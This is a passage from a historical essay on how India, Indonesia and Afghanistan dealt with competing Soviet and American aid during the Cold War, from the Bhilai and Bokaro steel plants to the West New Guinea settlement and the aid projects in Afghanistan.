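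Das Gupta thinks the donors' motives were mainly economic. West German firms in particular were selling India far more than they bought, and they did not want a good customer to go bankrupt. He adds that by 1958 few people doubted India's political stability or its position between the blocs.

The meeting became a permanent consortium, and the sums grew. In 1961 India asked for $1.5 billion over two years. Time reported that the United States surprised the other members by offering $1 billion if they would match it, and that June the consortium pledged more than $2 billion. Because the pledge exceeded India's request, it is hard to explain as a response to a threat.

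American grain came separately, under PL 480. The other main sources provided very unequal amounts of aid. The table's proportions for the early years come from *West's Aid To India In Critical Year*, a January 1958 newspaper report in Papers Past. Its data on Soviet aid come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities to Support Expansion of India's Steel Industry* (1963), and the American figure comes from Time's *Foreign Aid*.

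| Donor | What the figure covers | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Western governments | Given or promised for the second plan by January 1958 | about 1,260 |
| Eastern bloc | Same | about 420 |
| World Bank | Same | about 210 |
| Soviet Union | Committed from 1955 to June 1963 | 811 |
| Soviet Union | Actually drawn by June 1963 | 295 |
| United States | 1962 alone | 775 |
| Consortium | Pledged for the first two years of the third plan, from 1961 | over 2,000 |

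The United States provided almost as much in one year as the Soviet Union had promised in eight, and India had used little more than a third of that Soviet aid. According to Das Gupta, West Germany alone gave more than the whole Soviet bloc.

### Khrushchev's 70 per cent

Khrushchev countered such comparisons by estimating that Soviet aid had "catalyzed" 70 per cent of the aid India received from the West. Manu Bhagavan cites this estimate from Engerman's book in his review for Raghavan and colleagues. Applied to the totals of early 1958, it implies that Western governments would have given about $380 million instead of $1,260 million without Soviet aid. Every dollar from the Eastern bloc would have brought India roughly two more from the West.

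The figure is a very poor measure of how much Western aid Bhilai prompted. Nobody can observe what the West would have given without Bhilai, and Khrushchev had every reason to put the share high, since he was claiming credit for his rivals' money. The figure is better evidence of how he justified the programme. A leader who believes that modest loans make the Americans spend heavily can tell himself that he has helped India far more than his own budget suggests. Khrushchev also had longer-term hopes. Andreas Hilger, a third reviewer, found Soviet officials comparing the Indian steel towns to Magnitogorsk, the Soviet steel city of the 1930s, and expecting them to produce a real working class with socialist values.

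Soviet aid probably did prompt the United States to give India more. Brookings describes Bhilai as a shock that forced the United States to increase its support, and the timing fits. But the currency crisis would have alarmed India's creditors anyway, and Americans were also worried about China. In 1959 Senator John F. Kennedy told voters that India and communist China were in a race for the leadership of Asia and that India had to win it.

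A rough check is to see what happened when Soviet lending slackened. The CIA counted only $90 million in new economic aid from the Soviet Union, China and their allies to all poor countries in the first half of 1963. Yet the consortium went on pledging around $1 billion a year to India until the middle of the decade. If Soviet loans had been drawing in most of the Western money, one would expect some decline. (The war with China in 1962 gave the West a new reason to be generous, so the check is far from decisive.)

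### Bokaro

India's planned fourth state mill, at Bokaro, offered the Americans a chance to match Bhilai. A survey by US Steel estimated the foreign cost at $892 million by 1971, which would have made it the largest American aid project anywhere. Kennedy, now president, supported it. Many in Congress disliked paying for a government-owned plant in a country they considered ungrateful, and a committee on foreign aid had just advised against financing such state enterprises, Time reported.

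In August 1963 the CIA predicted that India would probably ask Moscow for help with the Bokaro steel plant if Washington refused. Its analysts were not sure Moscow would agree. The project would more than double Soviet aid to India, and the American design called for 170-ton steel converters, while the largest the Soviets had built held 100 tons. But the analysts thought the political advantage might outweigh these drawbacks.

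American officials knew India could turn to the Soviets for help with the Bokaro steel plant, but Congress blocked the American money anyway. In November 1963 Robert Komer, a White House adviser, told Kennedy that Chester Bowles, the ambassador to India, feared the Soviets would get the credit for Bokaro by offering much less than the $500 million that Washington "couldn't swallow". Komer saw little he could do "without annoying the Congress" (*Memorandum From Robert W. Komer of the National Security Council Staff*, 1963).

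Bowles was right. Ministers told the lower house of parliament (Lok Sabha, 1965) that the agreement provided a Soviet credit of up to 190 million roubles, about $211 million, on the same terms as Bhilai. According to *Forging the Indian Steel Industry*, Indian factories would supply nearly 65 per cent of the equipment, so the plant needed $200 million of imports, compared with $512 million under the US Steel plan. India saved scarce foreign currency but got a mill with higher running costs. Moscow won the prestige cheaply, perhaps because by then it was no longer competing with an American bid.

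The White House was willing to pay for the Bokaro steel plant, but Congress was not. A country's threat to turn to the other superpower may worry a president, but it doesn't work if the legislature would be glad to see that country go.

### Fighters and the war with China

India wanted to build its own supersonic fighter, the HF-24, which German engineers had designed in Bangalore, but India had no suitable engine for it. Das Gupta, writing for Raghavan and colleagues, says that Western countries failed to provide one and that Moscow refused to help because Germans had developed the aircraft. India then decided in 1962 to buy the Soviet MiG-21.

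By then Nehru expected a Chinese attack across the disputed Himalayan border, and he sought Soviet aircraft more for protection than for a better price. According to Engerman, he thought American aircraft could help India fight a war, whereas Soviet aircraft might prevent one, because China would hesitate to attack a customer of its own ally.

After China complained to Moscow, Khrushchev secretly postponed delivery of the fighters, telling the Chinese but not the Indians. Chinese troops attacked in October 1962. Bhagavan writes that the delay essentially gave them a green light, which is probably too strong. A few new fighters could hardly have been ready for combat that autumn, and China had its own reasons for fighting. But the Chinese did learn that Moscow would put their objections ahead of its promise to India, at least for a few weeks.

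On 29 October 1962, Nehru told the American ambassador that India had to have aid, according to Riedel (2016) in *How Kennedy supported India against China in 1962 war*. The United States and Britain then sent arms. Steele (2002) finds that Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, saw a unique opportunity to use this aid to tilt India's non-alignment towards the West. At Britain's suggestion, they pressed India into talks with Pakistan over Kashmir.

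On 24 November, three days after China declared a ceasefire, Khrushchev told the Indian diplomat T.N. Kaul that the MiGs would come on the original schedule after all. Hilger argues that this gave India more room to manoeuvre in the Kashmir negotiations. The talks produced no agreement, and India kept Western arms without making the concession the West wanted. The revived Soviet offer probably helped. Khrushchev's reasons are harder to establish, but his quarrel with China was worsening, and he would not have wanted the Americans to become India's main supplier.

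### Grain by the month

In September 1965 India and Pakistan went to war, and the United States cut off arms to both. Moscow was already willing to let India manufacture Soviet weapons under licence, and arms now became the larger part of Moscow's relationship with India. India could manage without American weapons, but it still depended on American wheat.

The monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and India needed millions of tons of foreign grain a year. The Soviet Union could build a steel mill or sell a fighter, but it had been buying wheat abroad itself since 1963 and could not feed India. Washington therefore had no competition from Moscow in supplying the aid India needed most in those two years.

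After the last long PL 480 agreement ran out in 1965, President Johnson used India's need for American grain as leverage. He approved grain in small lots that often covered only a month or two, a policy that became known as the "short tether". He wanted the Indian government to spend more on farming, and Brookings also lists family planning and less criticism of the Vietnam War among the American conditions. India did put more into agriculture, though some of its own ministers already wanted to. Johnson got little on Vietnam, and in July 1966 the new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, called for an end to American bombing. According to Devpolicy's summary of Robert Rakove's view, the tactic left deep resentment among India's elite and arguably pushed the country towards Moscow.

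Johnson still worried about losing India. Tanvi Madan, in her review for Raghavan and colleagues, cites a November 1965 recording in which Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, suggested letting India "go communist". Johnson replied that people had said the same of Acheson and China. A patron can evidently fear losing a client and still put pressure on it, if the client has nowhere else to buy what it urgently needs.

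Western lenders also pressed India hard. In August 1965 a World Bank mission under Bernard Bell recommended devaluing the rupee. The finance minister, T.T. Krishnamachari, had vowed not to devalue and resigned in December, as The 1991 Project's *1966 Devaluation* recounts. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri was ready to devalue but died in January 1966, and his successor, Gandhi, cut the rupee from 4.76 to 7.50 to the dollar that June. Many Indians saw this as a humiliating concession in return for food and credit. When the consortium met late that year, the chairman noted India's new economic policies, and the members considered India's requests for non-project aid, which would pay for imports that its existing factories needed.

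The consortium had made this pressure easier to apply, because India could not set one Western lender against another so easily when they all read the same World Bank reports. But Das Gupta points out that a donor could hardly cut its contribution without shifting the burden to the others, so taking part became an expensive annual obligation. The arrangement thus protected the amount of money India received, even as it weakened India's bargaining position on policy.

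### The treaty of 1971

Moscow also became less generous after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. In 1970 it committed a total of $210 million in new economic aid to non-communist poor countries, the least since 1962, according to the CIA's *Aid and Trade Activities of Communist Countries in Less Developed Areas* (1971). India was not among the eleven recipients. Most of that year's loans carried interest of 3 to 4 per cent and had to be repaid in eight to ten years. The CIA's *Soviet Foreign Aid Loses Momentum* (1970) concluded that the programme's expense could not account for the slowdown.

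By the summer of 1971 India mainly needed protection. Pakistan's army was suppressing a revolt in East Pakistan, and millions of refugees had crossed into India. In July Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing, which raised the prospect that China and the United States would both support Pakistan in a war. On 9 August India and the Soviet Union signed a Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Cooperation. Each promised not to help anyone fighting the other, and to consult at once if either came under attack or threat of attack.

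American officials, and some Indians, saw the 1971 Indo-Soviet treaty as the end of non-alignment. Engerman told Walker (2018), in *Development Politics and India's Cold War Triangle*, that Indian officials insisted it was a treaty of friendship, not alliance. The text partly supports them, because it called for consultation without promising military help, and Moscow formally accepted India's policy of non-alignment. But in practice India had fewer alternatives. It fought Pakistan that December with largely Soviet equipment, while the United States suspended economic aid and sent an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal.

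India did not become a Soviet dependant. According to *Forging the Indian Steel Industry*, Moscow sold India crude oil in the 1970s without asking for hard currency, while cutting deliveries to its own allies in Eastern Europe. Moscow may have valued India more than those allies because India was larger and, unlike them, could still turn away from the Soviet Union.

### Who in India was bargaining?

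Engerman's main argument is that Indian ministers and officials used foreign donors' money and prestige against rivals in Delhi, which he calls "development politics". Prasanta Mahalanobis, the statistician behind the second plan, invited famous economists from East and West to his institute in Calcutta, and their presence lent authority to a plan for state-owned heavy industry that he already favoured. Keshav Dev Malaviya used Soviet and East European help to build a public oil industry. On the other side, B.K. Nehru, a finance official and later ambassador in Washington, wanted "free money", his term for aid not tied to a project. When negotiating with Western lenders, he used his own estimates of how much foreign capital India needed and ignored the Planning Commission's.

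India had sought aid to strengthen the state, but Engerman thinks it did lasting damage. A ministry with its own foreign backer could bypass the Planning Commission or the cabinet, which made it harder for the government to coordinate its policies. He argues that this contributed to the decay of Indian institutions in the late 1960s and 1970s.

The reviewers assembled by Raghavan and colleagues admire Engerman's research but doubt parts of his argument. Bhagavan objects that Engerman gives few baselines for judging whether aid or planning failed. He does compare India's annual growth per head of 0.3 per cent in the early 1960s with South Korea's 8.7 per cent, but leaves the causes of the gap open, and two countries so different could have diverged for many reasons.

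Das Gupta and Hilger complain that Engerman neglects other donors, especially West Germany and Japan. Engerman replied that adding them would have made the book richer without changing its central argument. His reply is fair for the quarrels in Delhi, since a ministry could exploit a German lender much as it exploited a Soviet one. It is a weaker defence when measuring superpower competition, because a West German bank protecting its export market might have lent to India even without Soviet involvement.

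The most damaging objection to Engerman's argument is that aid may not be what weakened India's institutions. Hilger notes that lines of authority in India had been blurred since independence, and that the pro-Soviet and pro-Western camps were less distinct than Engerman suggests. Malaviya bought Western equipment when it suited him, and Western money raised by B.K. Nehru paid for a plan that Mahalanobis had shaped. Madan adds that Indira Gandhi's turn to the left in the late 1960s was a political decision that had little to do with aid. In a separate review, Nageswaran also traces the decline to deep flaws in how the Indian state was built. Engerman replies that he never meant to present aid as the sole cause. He has strong evidence that officials used foreign donors against each other, but to show that this weakened the institutions he would need a comparison, perhaps with ministries that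 had no foreign patron.

### Threatening or courted?

India made few clear threats, which is not surprising if officials in Delhi were working against each other. When Jawaharlal Nehru travelled through Europe in 1956, the plan was already short of money, but he could not bring himself to ask for a loan. Das Gupta suspects that he found it too humiliating. B.K. Nehru argued to his colleagues that taking Soviet aid would put the much larger American aid at risk. An official who thought Soviet offers would lead Washington to offer more would have argued the opposite. India came closest to an exit threat over Bokaro, but it was only looking for another builder, and American analysts were the ones who spelled out the danger.

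A group of senior Indian officials on a mission to Moscow described their purpose as "diversifying dependence", a phrase Engerman found in the archives and quoted to Walker. The phrase describes insurance more than blackmail, since a country with two suppliers can refuse the worst demands of either without threatening to leave. India did refuse such demands for most of the years before 1965.

It is less clear whether non-alignment also brought India more money. Pakistan, an American ally, received between $320 million and $625 million a year from its own consortium in the early 1960s. This was well below India's total but more per head, since Pakistan had less than a quarter of India's population. President Eisenhower once said he was glad India had turned down an alliance, because supporting it as an ally would have cost more than the American public would accept.

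India's advantage was mostly that others wanted it to succeed and feared what would happen if it failed, and it had little control over how long that would last. American aid had partly aimed to prevent a step like India's 1971 treaty with Moscow, but when India signed it, the Nixon administration made no serious attempt to win India back.

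## Indonesia and the dispute over West New Guinea, 1957–1965

When the Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence in 1949, it kept the western half of New Guinea, which had perhaps 700,000 people, most of them Papuans. President Sukarno saw the territory, which Indonesians called West Irian, as the unfinished part of independence. Dutch governments kept it largely for prestige, and said that if they ever gave up sovereignty, it would go to the Papuans. By May 1963 Indonesia was governing the territory, mainly because the United States had put pressure on the Netherlands, its NATO ally.

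### From the United Nations to Moscow

Indonesia took its claim to the UN General Assembly every year from 1954 to 1957 but never won the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States abstained. After the last defeat, in November 1957, Indonesians seized Dutch businesses and the government expelled most of the remaining Dutch citizens. It also faced rebellious army officers on Sumatra and Sulawesi, whom the CIA secretly armed in 1958.

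That January the prime minister, Djuanda Kartawidjaja, asked to speak "friend-to-friend" with the American ambassador, Allison. Allison (1958) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Indonesia to the Department of State* that Djuanda said the Russians were pressing Indonesia hard to take ships and military equipment, and would settle payment terms after delivery. Djuanda hoped to stall until Sukarno came home from abroad. He had been keen for Sukarno to visit Cairo, where Nasser could describe the problems of receiving Soviet equipment. Djuanda never brought up American arms, and Allison thought he was honestly worried.

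Djuanda's words made a strong exit threat, though he may have been sincere. He told Washington that it had a competitor offering easy terms and that there was little time, and he seemed to want to refuse the offer. General Abdul Haris Nasution, the army chief, was blunter. According to *Military Modernizers*, a study of American aid to the army, he used an American oil company to pass a request for arms to the head of the US Navy, and added that he had a Soviet offer of 16 MiGs and 8 bombers to fall back on.

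The United States began aiding the Indonesian army in 1958 because it saw the army's officers as the main counterweight to the country's large communist party, the PKI. But it would not supply weapons for use against the Dutch, so Sukarno turned to the Soviet Union for them.

### How much Moscow lent

In April 1962, the State Department estimated that Moscow had committed $900 million in military aid to Indonesia since 1957, more than to any other country outside the Soviet bloc (quoted in History Beyond Borders' *Race and US policy on West Papua, 1960-62*). The CIA's *Possible Resumption of Soviet Aid to Indonesia* (1971), written after the deliveries had ended, gives a lower figure and separates credits from discounts.

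| Soviet arms agreements, in millions of dollars | List price | Discount | Credit to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 and 1959 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1960 | 283 | 83 | 200 |
| 1961 | 441 | 109 | 332 |
| 1962 | 95 | 26 | 69 |
| **Total, 1957–62** | **832** | **218** | **614** |
| 1963 and 1964 | 260 | 50 | 210 |
| **Total, 1957–64** | **1,092** | **268** | **824** |

The best figure for 1957–62 is therefore about $830 million, of which Indonesia had to repay about $614 million over up to ten years at 2 per cent interest. This is still an estimate because, as the CIA's *Pricing Soviet Military Exports* explains, analysts generally had to count the weapons delivered and assign a price to each type.

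Nearly nine-tenths of the total came in 1960 and 1961. Indonesia used it to buy jet fighters, twelve submarines, 26 Tu-16 bombers and the only cruiser Moscow sold to a developing country.

### Kennedy's choice

Eisenhower had opposed giving the territory to Sukarno. In an August 1962 letter quoted on the Dutch website gase.nl, he wrote that he did not know what had led to the "apparent reversal" of American policy.

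In April 1961, shortly before Sukarno was due in Washington and then in Moscow, Robert Komer of the White House staff argued for reversing US policy on West New Guinea. He thought Indonesia would get the territory sooner or later, whether by war, through the UN or in talks. If Washington moved towards Sukarno early, it might earn some credit for the result, but if it waited, Moscow would get all the credit. Komer did not expect help to make Sukarno a friend, but he called it "an indispensable holding operation" to stop him moving closer to the communist bloc. He thought a trusteeship followed by a Papuan plebiscite could save face for the Dutch, provided Sukarno understood that the trusteeship was only a transition.

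In September, Komer warned Kennedy that the communists were most likely to succeed Sukarno, and asked what holding mainland Southeast Asia would be worth with a hostile Indonesia behind it. He also thought the Dutch would do little to retaliate, because they probably would not harm their own interests to punish Washington, as Portugal might over Angola.

Others in the government disagreed. According to notes in the State Department's *Indonesia*, a collection of documents from 1961, another White House aide wanted "some real pressure" on the Dutch that October, but the department's offices for Western Europe and the UN opposed it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk was reluctant to get more involved. In November the United States voted for a UN resolution that favoured Papuan self-government over Indonesia's claim, but it failed to pass. Seven months after Komer first made his argument, with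 most of the Soviet arms already promised, American policy had not really changed.

On 15 January 1962 Dutch warships sank an Indonesian torpedo boat off New Guinea. Kennedy then concluded that the United States could not take on an East-West conflict in Indonesia as well as the one in Vietnam, as History Beyond Borders shows from a draft letter to his brother Robert, the attorney general. He also doubted that the Papuans could form a viable nation. John D. Rockefeller III wrote to Rusk that a war would end American oil interests in Indonesia, though Rusk denied that oil companies' wishes shaped his policy.

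The United States had been letting the Dutch fly troops to New Guinea through its Pacific airfields. In February 1962, about a hundred students attacked the American embassy in Jakarta in protest, and the United States withdrew its permission, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Robert Kennedy then visited Jakarta and The Hague. In *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, Kennedy (1962) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, had told him on 27 February that the Netherlands was anxious to settle and would talk in secret, preferably with a third party present.

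### Bunker's plan

Ellsworth Bunker, a retired American ambassador, served as the third party in talks between Indonesia and the Netherlands. The first talks, near Middleburg, Virginia, soon broke down. Indonesia would not continue until the Dutch agreed to hand over the territory, but the Dutch first wanted to know what would happen to the Papuans.

Bunker proposed that the UN take over the administration, pass it to Indonesia within two years and let the Papuans vote on their future later, under Indonesian rule. Komer suggested telling both governments that if they refused, the United States would "withdraw and let them fight". The Dutch had far more to lose from an American withdrawal, because they were hoping for American military help. Ooms (2014), in *Het Nieuw-Guineaconflict in nieuw perspectief*, writes that Kennedy secretly promised only that the Seventh Fleet would help to evacuate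 the white population. At the end of March Kennedy wrote to the Dutch prime minister, Jan de Quay, that neither the Netherlands nor the West could win a war there. A Dutch record at the Huygens Institute shows that Britain also urged The Hague to consider Bunker's plan carefully, because it feared that Indonesia would use force and that this would help the communists.

The Dutch ambassador, Herman van Roijen, gave Rusk his government's objections on 17 April. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he asked why Bunker's paragraphs on the transfer were so clear and the one on the Papuans' choice so vague. Accepting the transfer first, he said, was like signing a blank cheque. He also said his government did not feel that it faced overwhelming political or military force. He described the Indonesian infiltrators who had landed so far as "rather a pathetic lot" who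 surrendered when they ran out of food.

Washington had also pressed Sukarno earlier that month, warning that it might reconsider its part in the settlement if there were further attacks. Subandrio, Indonesia's foreign minister, promised restraint but replied that the Dutch would never yield without pressure. In late May the Dutch agreed to continue talks on the basis of Bunker's proposals, but insisted that they had not yet accepted a transfer.

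### Soviet crews in Indonesian uniforms

Indonesia could not yet use much of the weaponry it had bought. In June 1962 American intelligence counted four trained crews for the twelve submarines and ten for the 26 bombers. Indonesian commanders had judged in January that they could not launch a full invasion before 1963, but Sukarno had promised that the Indonesian flag would be raised over the territory during 1962. He also had reason to hurry because the Dutch were organising and arming the Papuans, and his generals expected a long jungle war against the Papuans to be harder than a short war against the Dutch.

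Subandrio went to Moscow in May to ask for help. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation Between N.S. Khrushchev and the Deputy First Minister* (1962) is one of the few Soviet records of the bargaining itself. Khrushchev agreed to send personnel who would instruct the Indonesians and "perhaps, act themselves", though he preferred mixed crews with as few Soviet men as possible. He described the aid as a blow against NATO and its Asian counterpart as well as the Dutch. He conceded much less on money. Alexei Kosygin, his deputy, halved what Indonesia paid towards Soviet specialists but refused to ease repayments of 22 million roubles a year for equipment. Khrushchev joked that people who did not repay their loans would find it harder to get new ones, and Subandrio dropped the request.

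In the case of the submarines, there is strong evidence that Soviet crews were ready to fight. Ooms draws on Khrushchev's memoirs and on accounts by the Soviet commander in Indonesia, the Indonesian admiral who led the invasion fleet and an Indonesian submarine captain, all of which describe Soviet participation. Six submarines had Soviet crews, who wore Indonesian uniforms without badges of rank. Their task, under the code name Alugoro, was to sink enemy ships around New Guinea. Soviet officers also helped the Indonesians plan the operation.

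The evidence on the bombers is more mixed. According to one Dutch intelligence report, Soviet airmen might fly on the bombers to operate the anti-ship missiles, but according to another, Sukarno would accept Soviet crews only in submarines, not in aircraft. Former Soviet officers claimed that one submarine had orders to sink a Dutch frigate at Manokwari on 15 August. Sceptics replied that no frigate was there, but Ooms found from ships' logs that there was one. However, the Indonesian captain said the area belonged to an Indonesian submarine.

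By August Indonesia had gathered sixty ships and 12,000 troops for the landing, with a parachute brigade in support. The Dutch had three destroyers, two frigates and two submarines in the area. On 15 August, with the invasion imminent, the two governments signed the New York Agreement. The UN would administer the territory from October and hand it to Indonesia from 1 May 1963, and the Papuans would have an "act of free choice" by the end of 1969.

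### The threat of realignment and the threat of war

Ooms concludes that the Dutch cabinet gave in to American pressure and to the danger of an attack, and that the Soviet crews increased both. The claim that they increased American pressure seems too strong. Ooms argues that the risk of Soviet forces fighting must have been decisive for Kennedy, but the warnings Ooms cites reached the White House in July. Kennedy had been pressing the Dutch since March at the latest, before Subandrio asked for crews. The warnings can explain the urgency of the last few weeks, but not why he chose to press the Dutch. The Dutch cabinet never discussed Soviet participation, because Dutch naval intelligence had not passed on the signs of it.

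The fear of losing Indonesia to Moscow best explains why Washington backed Sukarno against an ally. Komer had made that case nine months before the clash at sea, but the fear was not enough to change American policy in 1961, and it gave the Dutch no reason to leave. The danger of war forced Kennedy to choose between Indonesia and the Netherlands, and then left the Dutch facing an invasion without American support. Moscow probably mattered more to Indonesia as a supplier of submarines than as an alternative patron, since without a navy Indonesia could have stayed neutral and friendly with the Soviets and still lost votes at the UN for years.

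The Dutch might have left soon anyway. Komer thought they wanted to disengage but did not know how, and in April 1962 thousands marched in Amsterdam against sending more troops. The concession Indonesia won was over who would get the territory. With American backing, the Netherlands could have prepared it for independence, which Washington had voted for in November 1961.

### Losing both patrons

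Washington hoped that Sukarno, with his claim settled, would turn to Indonesia's failing economy. Instead he began a campaign of "confrontation" against Malaysia, a federation that Britain and Malaya formed in September 1963 from Malaya, Singapore and two British territories on Borneo. He called the federation a colonialist plot to encircle Indonesia and sent raiders across the border. Similar methods had worked in New Guinea, but Britain had tens of thousands of troops in the region and was willing to fight, and Washington would not press it to give way.

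Congress had already lost patience. Time's *foreign aid hoodwinked* put American aid to Indonesia since 1946 at $881 million and reported that the country had just bought three American jet airliners while its factories sat idle and its harbours silted up. The November 1963 amendment that threatened American wheat for Nasser's Egypt also applied to Sukarno. In March 1964 he publicly told the United States to go to hell with its aid, and most of it soon stopped.

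Moscow still supported Sukarno, and in a communiqué that autumn, reported in Papers Past, it endorsed his struggle against Malaysia and promised more equipment. Part of the new arms credit came from money meant for factories. The CIA found that the Soviet programme had not completed a single industrial plant in Indonesia, partly because Sukarno's campaigns left no money to install machinery rusting at the ports. Khrushchev fell from power that October, and Sukarno moved closer to China, by then Moscow's bitter rival. By the time Soviet deliveries stopped in 1965, Indonesia owed about $800 million and had repaid only about $60 million of its long-term debt.

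On the night of 30 September 1965 a group of soldiers kidnapped and killed six generals. The army blamed the PKI, whose exact role historians still dispute, and under General Suharto it destroyed the party. Soldiers and their civilian allies killed at least half a million people, and Suharto took power from Sukarno in stages by 1967. Moscow responded cautiously because, according to a CIA analysis, open support for the PKI might have pushed the new rulers further west or led them to renounce their debt to Moscow. The debt therefore gave Indonesia some leverage over Moscow.

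Suharto did not try to play the superpowers off against each other as Sukarno had. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf*, a review of a history based on his regime's archives, describes how he got Japan to halt aid while Sukarno was still president and then sought Western money for himself. In 1969 Western governments delivered $350 million, more than three times the economic aid Indonesia had received from Moscow in a decade. Without Soviet spare parts, most of the aircraft stopped flying. Late in 1970 Indonesia sold Japan four naval ships for about $250,000, though they had cost about $7 million. In the autumn of 1971 it still had to find a buyer for its cruiser, the *Irian*.

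### The Papuans

No Papuan signed the New York Agreement. In April 1962, Rusk had asked whether the Dutch could persuade the Papuans to accept the plan. Van Roijen replied that the Papuans were too intelligent to deceive, and that some would say the Dutch had sold them "down the river". According to History Beyond Borders, a diplomat from Dahomey (now Benin) warned that a vote under Indonesian administration would be open to bribery and intimidation, and by August Sukarno was boasting that the territory would remain Indonesian "to the end of time".

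Some Papuans had favoured Indonesia. History Beyond Borders reports that Silas Papare, a businessman, moved to Indonesia in the 1950s and represented West New Guinea in its parliament, but that Indonesian military aggression eventually pushed even him towards the independence movement. By the end of 1962, Indonesian troops were arriving while the UN was still in charge, and other Papuans were leaving the settlements for the countryside.

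Indonesia held the Act of Free Choice in 1969. Its officials selected just over a thousand Papuans to decide for the whole population. The Papuans voted in public and under military pressure, and unanimously chose to stay in Indonesia. The UN General Assembly took note of the result.

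## Afghanistan from competitive aid to Soviet invasion, 1955–1979

Moscow could do little when Indonesia's new rulers turned to the West, because Indonesia was thousands of miles away. But Afghanistan shared a long border with the Soviet Union. It was landlocked, and most of its trade passed through Pakistan, with which it was on bad terms. It was also one of the poorest countries in Asia. Yet it drew aid from both superpowers for about two decades.

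The Americans arrived first. Kurlander recounts that in 1946 the Afghan government hired Morrison-Knudsen, one of the builders of the Hoover Dam, to dam and irrigate the Helmand valley in the dry south. By 1953 the US Export-Import Bank had lent about $30 million for the work.

### The refusal of arms

Afghanistan's quarrel with Pakistan was over the Durand Line, a border the British had drawn through Pashtun lands in 1893. When Pakistan inherited the eastern side in 1947, Afghanistan demanded that the Pashtuns there be allowed to form their own state, "Pashtunistan". Mohammed Daoud Khan, a cousin of King Zahir Shah, became prime minister in 1953 and made this the main theme of Afghan foreign policy, according to the CIA's *The Durand Line and Pathan Issue* (1974). Meanwhile, Pakistan was joining the American alliance system and receiving American weapons.

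Daoud's brother Naim, the foreign minister, went to Washington in October 1954 to ask for arms as well. According to the State Department telegram *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Afghanistan* (1954), American officials told the Afghan ambassador, Mohammad Ludin, that they could not spare enough weapons for Afghanistan to resist an outside attack, and that a smaller delivery might cause trouble with the Soviets and strain the Afghan budget. The department privately told the embassy that Washington would consider military aid once Afghanistan got on better with Pakistan and Iran. It also instructed the embassy to assure Naim that the United States was setting no political preconditions for aid.

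In December 1954 the National Security Council rejected a proposal to raise economic aid to Afghanistan to $30 million a year. According to a State Department note on the meeting, it did so because a large increase might make the Soviets more interested in the country. Washington hoped that if it kept its own aid low, Moscow would not offer any.

Moscow offered aid anyway, and Pakistan's actions made this easier. In March 1955 Pakistan merged its western provinces, including the Pashtun areas, and an Afghan crowd sacked the Pakistani embassy in Kabul. Pakistan then closed the border for several months. *United States-Soviet Union Economic Aid to Afghanistan* (Hanifi, 1962) describes how Afghan traders had to fly lambskins, the country's main source of foreign currency, to Beirut. An American report, *The Political Significance of the Durand Line* (1978), later found that such closures usually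 made Kabul turn to Moscow, which promptly sent aid. In December 1955 Khrushchev and Bulganin visited Kabul, backed the Afghans over Pashtunistan and offered a $100 million credit.

An arms agreement followed in 1956. Daoud said it came "without any political strings attached", and Time's *Afghanistan* reported that the Afghans had tried to buy weapons elsewhere first. The CIA's *Afghanistan* (1973) values the agreement at $100 million, while Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Army vii. In Afghanistan from 1919* gives $25 million. The higher figure is probably the list price and the lower one the price Afghanistan was charged, because Moscow sold it nearly all its weapons at a 75 per cent discount.

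### Roads, dams and airports

The arms deal persuaded Washington to compete. *Roundtable Review 16-23* (McMahon, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) discusses Robert Rakove's history of the period, *Days of Opportunity* (2023). One reviewer, Carter Malkasian, quotes the American policy of 1956, which called for a few projects that would give "immediately visible evidence" of American friendship. In his reply, Rakove explains that Afghanistan mattered to Washington mainly because Pakistan and Iran, now American allies, insisted that its alignment was vital to them. The United States could not hope to win Afghanistan over but was unwilling to let the Soviet Union do so.

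PL 480 allowed outright grants of wheat in emergencies such as famine. American officials privately doubted that Afghanistan qualified, but they kept approving grants for nearly a decade, and no other country received them so consistently. Afghan negotiators also won a concession on an American highway to the Iranian border, gaining another 0.7 metres of width by arguing that people would take a road that was too narrow as a comment on American generosity.

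Kabul kept the two donors apart by placing most American projects in the south and most Soviet projects in the north, next to the Soviet border. Both donors also had projects around the capital. The CIA's 1973 memorandum has the fullest accounts.

| Millions of dollars | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arms agreements to 1972, at list price | 455 | almost none |
| Arms bill left after the discount | about 114 | – |
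| Economic aid promised | over 800 | about 420 |
| Economic aid drawn | about 600 | most of it |
| *Economic aid promised by 1971, by purpose:* | | |
| Roads and other transport | 260 | 110 |
| Gas, oil and minerals | 195 | 10 |
| Farming and irrigation | 120 | 110 |
| Food and other goods | 75 | 130 |
| Education and technical help | 35 | 50 |

The Soviet Union promised Afghanistan about as much economic aid as it had promised India by 1963, though India had some thirty times as many people. It also gave Afghanistan a far larger discount on arms than the roughly one-quarter that Indonesia received. American aid was smaller in total, but about three-quarters of it was grants, while much of the Soviet aid was credit.

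Soviet engineers built about two-thirds of the 2,000 miles of road built or paved in Afghanistan after 1956. The most important stretch ran north from Kabul over the Hindu Kush, through the Salang tunnel, which opened in 1964. It connected with roads to the Soviet border and gave Afghanistan a trade route that Pakistan could not close. A 500-mile American road in the south-east joined about 1,000 miles of Soviet road to link the main cities in a ring. The Americans built an international airport at Kandahar, which one of their own ambassadors called "a monstrosity in the desert". The Soviets built Kabul's airport and its control tower, and American technicians installed the equipment that ran it.

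The Helmand project did worse. It received about $100 million in American aid over twenty years, but its planners had ignored the salt in the soil and underestimated the work involved. In *New book unveils untold story of U.S. engagement in Afghanistan*, an interview with Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Rakove says that American experts doubted the scheme would have been feasible even in the United States. Washington spent decades trying to avoid an embarrassing failure. Afghanistan also often had to cover the local costs of foreign aid projects.

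### Less aid, more arms

Relations with Pakistan broke down again in September 1961, and the border stayed closed until 1963. The closure did so much damage that Daoud had to resign in March 1963. Fair's review of *Days of Opportunity* credits the Kennedy administration's diplomacy with helping bring about both his resignation and the border's reopening.

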